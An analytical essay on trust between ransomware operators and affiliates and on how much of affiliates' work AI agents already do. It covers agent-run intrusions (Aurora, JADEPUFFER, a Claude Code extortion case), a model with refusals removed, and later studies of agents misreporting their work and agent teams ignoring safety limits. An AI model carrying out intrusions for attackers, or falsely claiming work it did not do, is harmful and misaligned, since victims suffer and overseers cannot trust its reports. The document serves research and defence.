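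Lusthaus thinks it would be wrong to call this a failure, since ordinary courts also leave many cases unresolved. His historical evidence is stronger. In the 1990s, profit-seeking cybercriminals mostly worked alone or in small groups, and they began to cooperate on a large scale only after forums replaced chat channels that kept no records. When an FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading forum of the 2000s, many experienced criminals retreated into small circles of people they knew. Other things also changed over those years, but the retreat is hard to explain if the forums' rules and records made no difference.

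Evidence from Darkode is less useful for understanding ransomware franchises, because the forum closed before the big affiliate programmes appeared and its typical dispute was over a few hundred dollars. Most traders would rather lose $300 than their reputation, but BlackCat had to weigh its reputation against $22 million.

### Deposits and forum courts

The most important courts for ransomware crews were on two Russian-language forums, XSS and Exploit. The accuser posted a complaint with chat logs, payment records or screenshots. The accused replied, other members commented, and an administrator ruled. The Daily Swig's *Cybercrime forums developing court-like system for dispute resolution* reports that trusted members also checked the evidence, since chat logs are easy to forge.

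Jon DiMaggio of the security company Analyst1 found more than 600 such cases on one forum, most involving a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. In SecurityWeek's *Money, Reputations at Stake in Dark Web Courtrooms*, he says that losers almost always pay, because refusing would cost them more in lost business. This can't be compared directly with Darkode's 9.4%, because DiMaggio is describing cases where an arbitrator had ruled against the accused, while Lusthaus counted every complaint. DiMaggio's claim is also an impression rather than a count, and his reasoning holds only if the award is small compared with the loser's future earnings.

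An operator can make its promises more believable by leaving a deposit with a forum's administrator, who can use it to pay cheated affiliates. REvil deposited $1 million in bitcoin on one forum, and DarkSide left 22 or 23 bitcoin (accounts differ) with the forum XSS. The deposit also advertises the programme by showing that the operator has funds and expects to stay. Ordinary escrow, for which guarantors charge about 3% to 5%, suits the sale of a stolen database better than a ransomware partnership, because the ransom comes from a victim who has no reason to pay it to the forum's guarantor.

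DarkSide's closure led to a claim on its deposit at the XSS forum. On 14 May 2021, a user called qwerty1, who had opened a new account for his own safety, told the forum that a victim had paid and that DarkSide owed him 80%. *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021) reports that DarkSide did not object to paying him from the deposit. The administrator asked other creditors to come forward and reminded them that the forum divides a deposit among claimants in proportion to their claims.

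There was little to divide, since the deposit was worth only about $1.3 million at the bitcoin price when Colonial paid. At the rate qwerty1 quoted, the affiliate's share of Colonial's 75-bitcoin ransom would have been 60 bitcoin, nearly three times the deposit. The analytics company Elliptic estimated that DarkSide had collected just over $90 million in all, according to Paganini (2021), in *Bitcoins of DarkSide ransomware gang still locked in hacker forum’s escrow*.

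Another man who said he was an affiliate got nothing. DarkSide denied knowing him. He could not name the victim, and he had no logs because DarkSide had closed its systems. When the arbitrator could not approve his claim, he publicly accused DarkSide of an exit scam (Dissent, 2021, *Secret Chats Show How Cybergang Became a Ransomware Powerhouse*). The forum banned DarkSide shortly afterwards, but the ban did little to punish it because it had already shut down.

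Affiliates had little faith in these courts when the accused was powerful. After the evidence against REvil came out, one forum member compared bringing a case against it to arbitrating against Stalin.

### The 2021 ban

By then, the forums no longer wanted ransomware cases. On 13 May 2021, while Colonial was still in the news, the administrator of XSS banned ransomware affiliate programmes, rentals and sales, complaining of "too much publicity", according to Flashpoint's *DarkSide Faces XSS Ban, Servers Seized* (2021). Exploit followed the next day, and even DarkSide praised the decision. DiMaggio told The Daily Swig that the forums earned plenty from other business and that ransomware was not worth the risk to them.

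The ban pushed ransomware disputes out of the two established courts, but not completely. XSS still handled the claims against DarkSide's deposit. According to Analyst1's *Ransomware Diaries*, the forums later relaxed their rules a little, and in early 2024 an access broker was able to bring a case against LockBit over payment. Analyst1 names the complainant as "michon" and says that XSS and Exploit both banned LockBitSupp on 30 January. Flare's *LockBit's Conversation on XSS Forum with an Initial Access Broker* (2024) calls the broker "aa" and dates the XSS ban to February.

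That ban hurt LockBit after police took over its systems on 19 February. Its spokesman had to use RAMP, and Trend Micro argues that LockBit could have reassured its affiliates better if he had still had his accounts on the two main forums.

Russian-speaking criminals started promoting RAMP in July 2021 as a place to discuss ransomware freely, according to DarkOwl's *Darknet forum RAMP4U seized by FBI* (2026). Affiliates could complain there, but Notchy's case showed that the forum's administrator could not make BlackCat pay, even if he agreed that it had cheated.

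These courts also depend on a few people. In July 2025, police in Kyiv arrested the alleged administrator of the XSS forum. Europol says he settled disputes and guaranteed transactions, and investigators estimate he made €7 million from advertising and fees (The Hacker News, *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv*, 2025). The FBI seized the RAMP forum on 28 January 2026, taking it offline (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Takes Down RAMP Ransomware Forum*).

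Recruitment barely paused. Flare collected an advertisement that DragonForce posted the same day on another forum, Rehub, and one that The Gentlemen posted five days later. DragonForce promised "stable payments", which suggests that affiliates worry about getting paid. A new forum can publish advertisements immediately, but Lusthaus's interviewees said that a trusted guarantor needs years to build a reputation. Affiliates in 2026 therefore have few places to take a complaint, even though they can choose from many programmes.

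### Control of keys and panels

Operators can discipline affiliates much faster through their own systems, by suspending an account or withholding a decryption tool. LockBit's panel had a field for the existing affiliate who had referred each newcomer, presumably so administrators could trace a bad recruit back to that affiliate. Trend Micro found that an unfinished version of LockBit's malware checked the date and ran only for a limited period, which would have made it harder for a departing affiliate to keep using it.

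All these controls favour the operator, even a dishonest one. The operator is the partner most likely to be accused of cheating, and it also holds the evidence. BlackCat suspended Notchy's account when it owed him money, and when DarkSide closed, an affiliate lost the logs he needed to prove his claim.

The affiliate has stolen data and inside knowledge. He can threaten to leak the data, sell it or take it to a rival, and he can publish the operator's manuals and chats. Each partner can hurt the other, so both have a reason not to cheat. But the threat works only while both still have something to lose, and carrying it out rarely recovers the money.

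### The victim has to believe the promise

Any money the partners might steal from each other comes from a victim who has chosen to pay a criminal. Max Smeets, whom the National Crime Agency allowed to study LockBit's seized records, calls this the "trust paradox". According to Computer Weekly, the paradox is that a group that deceives and steals for a living must persuade its victims that it will keep its word.

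LockBit argued in its ransom notes that if it failed to supply decryption tools or delete data, "nobody will pay us in the future". This reasoning is sound for decryption tools. LockBit's affiliates usually offered to unlock two files for free, and a victim who pays soon discovers whether the tool works. Negotiators and insurers can remember which groups deliver.

Victims who pay a ransomware group to delete their stolen data can't tell that it kept a copy unless the files reappear or police seize the servers. Krebs on Security cites a National Crime Agency official as saying that LockBit never deleted data after victims paid, while Computer Weekly says only that it often didn't. LockBit had little to gain by deleting anything, since victims paid without being able to check.

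The partnership weakens the promise further. The operator makes the promise, but the affiliate may have his own copy of the data, as Notchy did. Even an honest operator could not guarantee that a former affiliate would never use that copy again.

Some victims pay mainly to keep the attack quiet, but this may not work either. In what he calls an initial analysis, Smeets compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused, and found that those that paid were more likely to be written about. The payment may not have caused the publicity, since companies that suffered the worst disruption may have been more likely both to pay and to attract reporters.

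Victims seem to trust attackers less. Flare found criminals circulating an analysis that attributed falling payments to better backups, faster recovery and distrust of attackers who keep data after being paid. LockBit's income collapsed after police exposed its lies. Smeets counted only eight payments to the relaunched programme between December 2024 and April 2025, and even Forescout's count of 19 is low for a group that once had 80 paid affiliates. LockBit had also lost experienced affiliates and servers, so the damage to its reputation can't explain the whole decline.

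### Problems that come from affiliates being people

Some of the cheating in this business comes from the operator, and victims would have reason to doubt a criminal's promise even if he worked alone. But an operator that relies on human affiliates also faces these problems:

1. **Slacking.** An affiliate may put little effort into an attack, and the operator cannot easily tell laziness from bad luck.
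2. **Side deals.** He may negotiate privately, or report a smaller ransom than he received.
3. **Reused data.** He may keep a copy of the stolen files and demand a second payment or take them to a rival.
4. **Forbidden targets.** He may attack a hospital or a Russian company because he gets most of the ransom, while the operator attracts most of the attention.
5. **Departure.** He may move to a better-paying programme and take his skills and contacts with him.
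6. **Leaks.** He may publish chats and manuals because of a grievance or a political loyalty, or give them to the police.
7. **False identity.** He may have been a police officer or researcher from the start.
8. **Fear of being cheated.** He knows that the operator may disappear with his money, so he may demand a deposit, a larger share or the right to collect the ransom himself.

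## How much of an affiliate's work do AI agents already do?

AI agents already do a good part of the work in the middle of a ransomware attack. Once someone is inside a victim's network, an agent can explore it, look for passwords and extend the attacker's control. Investigators have found agents doing this for at least one franchise. People still tend to choose the victims, and there is no good evidence yet of an agent negotiating a ransom by itself or laundering one.

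How much investigators can learn about an AI agent's role in an attack depends on whose computers they have examined. The victim's network may hold the attacker's commands and the times they arrived, but it rarely shows whether a person or a program wrote them. Much better but rarer evidence comes from the attacker's own computer or account with a model supplier, which may also contain the instructions the attacker gave the agent.

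### Attacks that use AI and attacks that AI runs

The security company Bitdefender sorts attacks involving AI into three categories, which Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, defines as follows:

- In an **AI-generated** attack, a model writes the malware.
- In an **AI-assisted** attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster.
- In an **AI-operated** attack, AI carries out the intrusion itself. It chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts.

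AI does much of an affiliate's work only in AI-operated attacks. The other two categories describe how people make malware, which is mostly the operator's job in a franchise.

Statistics about "AI attacks" often combine all of these with attacks that use AI's popularity as bait. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews cases from the company's monitoring service from July 2025 to June 2026. Staff had tagged 86 of them as involving AI. The review found that 25 of these were harmless developer tools that had set off an alarm, 27 mentioned AI only incidentally, and 34 involved real attackers.

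But nearly all of those 34 attackers had disguised malware as popular AI software, most often Claude, and none had used AI to break in. Sophos' analysts then added four cases they had found in other ways, which brought the total to 38. Attackers used AI as a tool in only three of the 38, and all three were among the four added cases.

In one of the three, someone used an AI coding assistant to develop and test software for avoiding detection. In another, an attacker used a coding agent to build a remote-control program whose public development history recorded which changes the agent had made. The third was a ransomware attack using software so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand. Sophos suspects that AI wrote some of that attacker's software but calls the evidence circumstantial. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent running an attack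 with little human involvement.

The Sophos review is useful evidence against the idea that agents were behind most attacks by the middle of 2026. It is weaker evidence that they were behind none, because Sophos mostly sees its customers' machines, and an agent that uses ordinary administrative tools looks much like a person using them. The review also stops at the end of June, before most of the evidence about ransomware agents came out.

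### Aurora: agents inside the network

The clearest evidence from a working franchise concerns Aurora, because investigators obtained the instructions attackers gave their agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that in late August Sophos recovered records from Cursor, an AI coding assistant that can also run commands. The attackers gave the agents logins for a victim's network, a target and an objective. With little guidance, the agents mapped the network, searched files and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine.

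In some networks the agents gained administrative control of the whole system, and three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site. People had broken in beforehand and deployed the ransomware afterwards. They also intervened while the agents were working, for example by telling one to stop using a method that might attract attention.

Other evidence comes from the open server through which CloudSEK found one of Aurora's affiliates. Another security company, Gambit Security, published its own study in August. Markovic notes that the two companies apparently worked from the same files, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation of it.

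Gambit found that an attacker had used an AI agent against ten victims in the spring of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* dates the activity from 8 April to 26 May. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives the end date as 21 May and adds that Reuters counted at least seven companies with confirmed breaches. The attacker sometimes gave the agent only a goal, and at other times told it which tool to use or gave it a plan to follow.

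Most of the agent's commands failed on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, and others produced only a report of the failure. On this evidence, the affiliate had a fast assistant that made many mistakes and needed somebody to decide what to try next.

CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* (2026) reports that the affiliate compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July, using much the same routine each time, and got deep into the networks of seventeen. CloudSEK describes him using the agent to plan attacks in the final weeks of that period, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's logs from April and May. Perhaps he used it for hands-on work first and for planning later. Nobody has compared his results with and without the agent, so it is not clear how many of these organisations he would have compromised anyway.

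Markovic also reports Sophos's high-confidence assessment that the group behind Aurora used AI to test whether its tools could avoid detection, then gave similar technology to its associates for use in attacks. If that is right, Aurora's associates are agent-equipped affiliates whose operator supplies the AI as well as the ransomware.

According to Sophos, someone in The Gentlemen's leaked chats promoted an open-weight model with its refusals removed in April 2026, which is a sign of interest but not evidence that members used it. Affiliates may have had few other places to get a complete system. In the first half of 2026, ZeroFox saw a busy trade in criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts, but no ready-made kits for attacking with agents.

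### 3AM: an agent inferred from the clock

In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM franchise broke into a school in the UK, then linked its network to those of other schools so that accounts from one would work in another. Investigators had evidence only from the victim's side. Baciu calls the attack a hybrid, in which a person did some of the work at the keyboard and a language model probably did the rest.

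The main evidence is that the attacker took about as long to rewrite a failed command as to repeat it, when a person would normally need longer to rewrite it. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. A slightly altered version followed after 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite that used a different tool came 47 seconds after that.

Bitdefender found that nine retries came between 40 and 101 seconds apart regardless of how much had changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model dealt with the errors. The commands also had features typical of a model's work, such as numbered revisions of the same script and a technical detail that contradicted the manufacturer's manual, as if written from memory.

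This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a small sample. A well-prepared attacker might have had alternative commands ready to paste, which would also make sending a rewritten command as quick as repeating the old one. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's machine, so it could not identify a model or tell whether one was running on its own. A person may have been copying commands and error messages back and forth between a chatbot and the victim's network. Gaps of 40 seconds or more would fit this fairly well, since a program connected directly to a model can respond faster.

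An affiliate who pastes in every command still has to sit through the attack, even if he no longer needs to know how to fix the commands that fail. An agent that handles its own retries leaves him free to work on another victim. The evidence from 3AM fits both possibilities, though it suggests more clearly that the affiliate got help with skills than that he saved time.

### JADEPUFFER: how much is "end-to-end"?

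JADEPUFFER is the best-known ransomware operation claimed to be fully automated. In *JADEPUFFER*, a July report for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented extortion operation that a language model drove "end-to-end". The attacker entered through a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, searched the machine for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server.

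Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, the small programs that the attacker sent to carry out each step. Many contained comments explaining why a target was valuable, which people seldom write in code they will use only once. After failing to log in to an account it had just created, the attacker took 31 seconds to send a 15-line fix that removed the account, corrected the cause of the error and created the account again. Clark argues that a person could not have diagnosed the problem and written the fix so quickly.

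The agent also reacted to text that somebody had planted on the machine, which suggests that it understood the words. The planted text may mean that the first machine was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig recorded so much of the attack.

The agent handled the intrusion more competently than the extortion. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, but it displayed the decryption key only once and never stored it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that a victim who paid would have got nothing back, although the key might have survived if the attacker kept a log of the agent's output. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

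Even the payment address may not have belonged to the attacker. It is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and the attacker may have chosen it deliberately. Sysdig could not tell which because it never saw the instructions the attacker gave the agent.

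RUSI rejects the description "end-to-end" because it thinks a person stayed in charge throughout. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel also stresses that a human operator directed the model, in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). He thinks the lost key and the odd payment address point to an amateur.

Sysdig's evidence supports part of this objection. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password, and Sysdig does not know where the password came from. A person may have supplied it along with the target. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's follow-up later in July, makes a narrower claim than the headlines did. It describes the first attack as proof that "a human can point an agent at an environment" and leave a model to carry out the extortion.

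But RUSI gives no evidence that a person oversaw every stage, and the 31-second repair makes it unlikely that anyone approved each command. The most plausible account is that a person picked the target and provided the servers, and the agent then did the technical work from the break-in to the ransom note. Bitdefender would call this an AI-operated attack, though it still needed somebody to start it and somebody to answer any emails from the victim.

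The attacker quickly corrected its worst mistake, according to the follow-up. JADEPUFFER returned to the same machine in July with the same contact address and a purpose-built encryption program. This time the program protected the key so that the attacker could restore the files. The program singled out trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. When the agent could not download the program as planned, it wrote and revised scripts until it found another way to run it, which took less than six minutes.

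The attacker had a finished encryption program and no longer relied on an agent to improvise the encryption. Sysdig does not establish whether a person or a model wrote the program. ZeroFox had judged that agents were likely to produce extortion demands that did not work, and a finished program removes one reason to expect that.

JADEPUFFER still did much less than an affiliate in a large franchise. The encryption program had no function for stealing data, and Sysdig saw no leak site or payment portal. Neither of its reports mentions a victim who paid.

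### Data theft without a franchise

The strongest evidence of agents handling the later stages of extortion came almost a year earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. The case did not involve a franchise or any encryption.

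According to Anthropic, Claude helped break into the networks, decided which data to take, studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. In a franchise, an experienced affiliate or a specialist negotiator would do these jobs. Anthropic was well placed to describe what Claude did because it could see the instructions and the model's replies, but it was less able to know what happened afterwards. It reported the demands but no payments. It banned the accounts involved.

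Some extortion groups have since used models in a similar way. RUSI cites a GuidePoint Security report that FulcrumSec, a group that mainly steals data, used a language model to search stolen files for material that would put pressure on the victim during negotiations. Stolen files are often too numerous and disorganised for a small crew to read, and may be in a language its members know poorly. But somebody also has to judge whether the victim is bluffing and when to accept a lower payment.

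A card-theft campaign from the summer of 2026 shows how much agents can do when the crime requires no negotiation. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a server that Gambit recovered from a criminal who used several open-source agent programs against hundreds of online shops. Between 10 and 15 September the agents started 105 attack projects, and the criminal compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The campaign yielded at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies.

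The criminal wrote 1,951 instructions to the agent that coordinated the campaign, only a few for each target. Most were short and told it to start an attack or what to try next. Other agents looked for weaknesses and worked on the break-in for hours, choosing a different route for nearly every company. The Aurora affiliate seems to have supervised his agent much more closely, and people did the break-in there.

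The $25 in the title comes from the criminal's own accounts, in which 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each. That is the cost of examining a company. If the September projects cost about the same and each had a different target, the cost per company broken into would have been closer to $100, still far less than a skilled intruder could expect to earn for the same work.

Gambit confirmed much of the damage using the stolen data and malicious code found on live websites. For the rest, it relied partly on the agents' own reports, which may contain errors, and 57 of the 105 projects were no longer available to examine. In some cases, the agents' cleanup deleted the victim's data. That may not matter to a card thief, but a ransomware affiliate who destroys the files can't sell them back to the victim.

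A thief can sell stolen cards to someone other than the victim, so the thief does not need a brand or a decryption tool and does not have to persuade the shop to pay. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can break in with little help, but not much evidence about whether they could collect a ransom.

### What agents can do in tests

Official tests give a better idea of what the models could do than criminal cases, which show only what attackers have tried. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step without human help.

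One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. In later AISI tests, a newer version of that model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

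AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every finished run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find unplanned weaknesses.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Thesis9 cautions against assuming that a criminal could do the same to a real company, because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

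An affiliate using a commercial model could not count on any of those conditions. Open-weight models come closer to meeting them, because their makers cannot enforce safeguards on other people's computers. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. At advertised prices, a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the strongest open-weight model and $1.19 with a weaker one.

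The gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed roughly the same since then, while both have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model whose files became available in November matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest range. If the gap persists, criminals could have a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027.

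Cyber ranges test only part of an affiliate's job. The earlier ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, and none of these results measures whether a model can pick a victim that will pay or keep a negotiation going for weeks. The ranges also lack active defenders. Human affiliates often have to avoid setting off alarms, and a model that succeeds in an unmonitored network may set off too many to succeed in a monitored one.

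Criminals' use of AI now seems to be catching up with what the models can do. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

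The centre attributed this largely to freely available agent programs combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had only tools that a typical attacker has. This fits the cases from Aurora and 3AM, where the agents did ordinary work. But the centre was describing attacks of all kinds and gave no figure for ransomware.

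### The affiliate's job, task by task

The table below covers the work an affiliate might do in a franchise. "Done by agents" means an agent has carried out most of the task in at least one well-documented case, usually under a person's direction. Nobody has counted how many franchise attacks involve agents, so the label does not mean most affiliates work this way. "Shared" means people and agents worked on the task together, or agents did it in some cases and people in others.

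| Task | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Still human | People supplied the targets at Aurora and in the card thefts, and probably did so for JADEPUFFER |
| Getting into the network | Shared | People broke in at Aurora; agents did so in the card thefts and apparently for JADEPUFFER |
| Exploring the network | Done by agents | Strong for Aurora and JADEPUFFER |
| Finding passwords and extending control | Done by agents | Strong for Aurora, though many commands failed at first |
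| Correcting failed steps | Done by agents | Strong for JADEPUFFER; an inference from timing for 3AM |
| Choosing and copying data | Shared | Claude chose data in the 2025 extortion case; there is less evidence from franchises |
| Encrypting files | Shared | People deployed the ransomware at Aurora; an agent did it for JADEPUFFER and at first lost the key |
| Setting the demand and writing the note | Shared | Claude did both in the 2025 case; JADEPUFFER's first note may have contained an invented payment address |
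| Negotiating with the victim | Still human | FulcrumSec used a model to find leverage, but no case shows an agent bargaining alone |
| Collecting and laundering the money | Still human | No case shows an agent doing this |
| Dealing with the operator | Still human | No case shows an agent doing this |

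## Which trust problems would disappear with human affiliates, and which would replace them?

Most of the cheating between operators and affiliates would disappear only if the operator ran the agents itself. An affiliate who uses agents is still a person with his own interests, and he needs fewer accomplices to act on them. An operator without affiliates would instead have to worry that its agents would make mistakes that financial incentives could not prevent, and that the company supplying the model could shut down all the agents at once.

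### The old problems under each arrangement

| Problem | Agent-equipped affiliate | Operator-run agents | Independent agent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slacking | Remains, mostly as unchecked work | Disappears, except among staff | Disappears |
| Side deals | Easier | Disappear, except among staff | Disappear |
| Theft of the ransom | Possible on both sides | Possible for insiders | Possible for outside helpers, such as launderers |
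| Leaving for a rival | Easier | Staff may leave with a copy of the system | Does not arise |
| Informing | Remains, with fewer accomplices | Fewer people, who each know more | Possible for outside helpers |
| Attacking forbidden targets | Remains | Happens by mistake | No operator to forbid anything |

Agents give an affiliate less reason to slack. In the earlier example, working hard cost him an extra $30,000 per attempt, so he needed at least 60% of the ransom to make the effort worthwhile. If agents cut that extra cost to $10,000, a 20% share would be enough. But much of his remaining work would be checking what the agents had done, and the operator can't see whether he does that either.

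Agents make it easier for an affiliate to settle with a victim without the operator knowing. Without agents, he may need one person to read the stolen files, another who writes good English, and perhaps a second intruder. Each of them expects a cut and could report him to the operator. Agents already do some of this work, so he may need fewer accomplices. The temptation is greatest when he has only stolen data, because he doesn't need the operator's decryption key.

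Either partner can still steal the ransom, because agents don't change whose wallet the victim pays into. An operator that runs its own agents has no affiliate to pay, but it still has to trust its staff. Conti's leader apparently left with most of the money even though the group employed most of its attackers directly.

Agents also make it easier for an affiliate to leave, because he can take them and their instructions to another programme or go independent. An operator who owns the agents doesn't face that risk, but an employee could copy the whole system and start a competing business. When Conti's malware leaked, outsiders got a tool but not the people who knew how to use it. A leaked set of agents might also supply some of that skill.

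An operation with fewer people is less likely to have an informer. Police also cannot join as affiliates if the operator recruits none. But each remaining member of a small team knows more about the business, so one informer could do more damage.

A human affiliate who uses agents can still attack a hospital because he wants the money. An operator's own agents have no such motive, but they may misidentify a target, and the operator would then have nobody else to blame. LockBit's leader could apologise for the attack on a children's hospital and say he had expelled the affiliate responsible, but that would make little sense if his own software had carried out the attack.

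Fewer partners would also mean fewer copies of the stolen data. In June 2026 a fairly new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that somebody apparently paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept victims' names and samples of the data. An operator that worked alone could more easily keep a promise to delete data, although victims still couldn't check that it had.

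### Mistakes that a bigger share cannot fix

A larger share can persuade an affiliate to work harder, and a deposit can discourage him from cheating. Neither has any effect on an agent, which has no money to gain or lose, so the operator has to test its agents and check their work instead.

The best evidence on how often agents get things wrong comes from lawful work, mostly programming and document review. Applying it to ransomware is an inference, because criminals may use different models and a defended network is not much like a folder of documents. But the agents in these studies made false reports even when nobody was obstructing them, and it is hard to see why they would report more accurately during an attack.

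Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how much they had covered. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent misled the user by claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

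Reports from everyday work are better but still poor. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent announced that it had fixed a database, but its repair routine had discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Research tasks may be worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

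A false report could be expensive for an extortionist. If an agent wrongly reports that it has copied a company's files, the operator may threaten to publish data it doesn't have, and a victim who asks for proof will find out.

Still, the operator would have a better chance of catching these mistakes than of catching a dishonest affiliate. It usually can't see what an affiliate does, but it can log everything an agent does and compare the log with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a program that does this for lawful coding work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting accurate and inaccurate reports.

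Checking takes time, though. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, once a user had challenged a false claim, dealing with it took on average another 4.3 messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. That is trivial for one attack, but it matters more to an operator that wants to run hundreds with a small staff, and the ability to do so is the main attraction of replacing affiliates.

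Human crews are unreliable too. In January 2020, Coveware was negotiating with a group that used the Dharma ransomware when the attackers vanished for several weeks. They later said that a virus had made the whole team ill. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse until the pandemic, when it concluded from other evidence about the group's location that the story could well be true. Using agents would only partly remove this risk, because the people who supervise them can still fall ill.

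### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an operator often can't solve the problem by having agents check each other. It builds on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that teams of agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at respecting ethical and safety limits.

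In one of the new experiments, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made sure it could not do both. They gave the task either to one agent or to a manager agent with eight programmers.

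With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's programs had a detection rate for sepsis patients 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team was less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it after noticing. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams across the models. Each agent tended to stick to its own part of the job and leave the overall result to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

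Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Using a stronger model did not guarantee an improvement. In a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. All five were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

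The comparison with crime is imperfect, because these teams mostly failed by putting the business goal ahead of safety, and a criminal might not mind that. But a ransomware operator also has requirements that span several steps, such as keeping the victim's files recoverable and avoiding victims on the forbidden list. If each agent does only its own part, the operator may not discover a failure until a victim who has paid complains. The remedy that worked in the study was a simple change of organisation, so this weakness may not last.

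### One fault, many victims

A careless affiliate spoils his own attacks. A faulty agent, or a faulty program that many agents use, can spoil everybody's.

Some agent errors are random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even under identical conditions. Such errors make any single attack harder to predict, but they average out over many attacks. By contrast, a fault in shared instructions or software affects every victim until somebody corrects it.

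VECT, a franchise that appeared in December 2025, shows how far a shared fault can spread. Check Point Research found in *VECT* (2026) that the franchise's malware permanently destroys part of every file larger than 128 kilobytes, which includes most documents and almost every database. The flaw was in the Windows, Linux and server versions, and in every release the researchers could find. VECT had offered the malware to every registered member of a large criminal forum, so any member who used it would have caused irreversible damage. By April its leak site listed only two victims.

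Human programmers could have made this mistake, and Check Point Research does not blame AI for it. The researchers suspected AI only in the malware's outdated list of countries to avoid, and thought old code might equally explain that. The evidence of AI involvement is slightly better for Sicarii, a group whose malware discards the key needed for decryption. Computer Weekly reports that the security company Halcyon believes with moderate confidence that the developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error.

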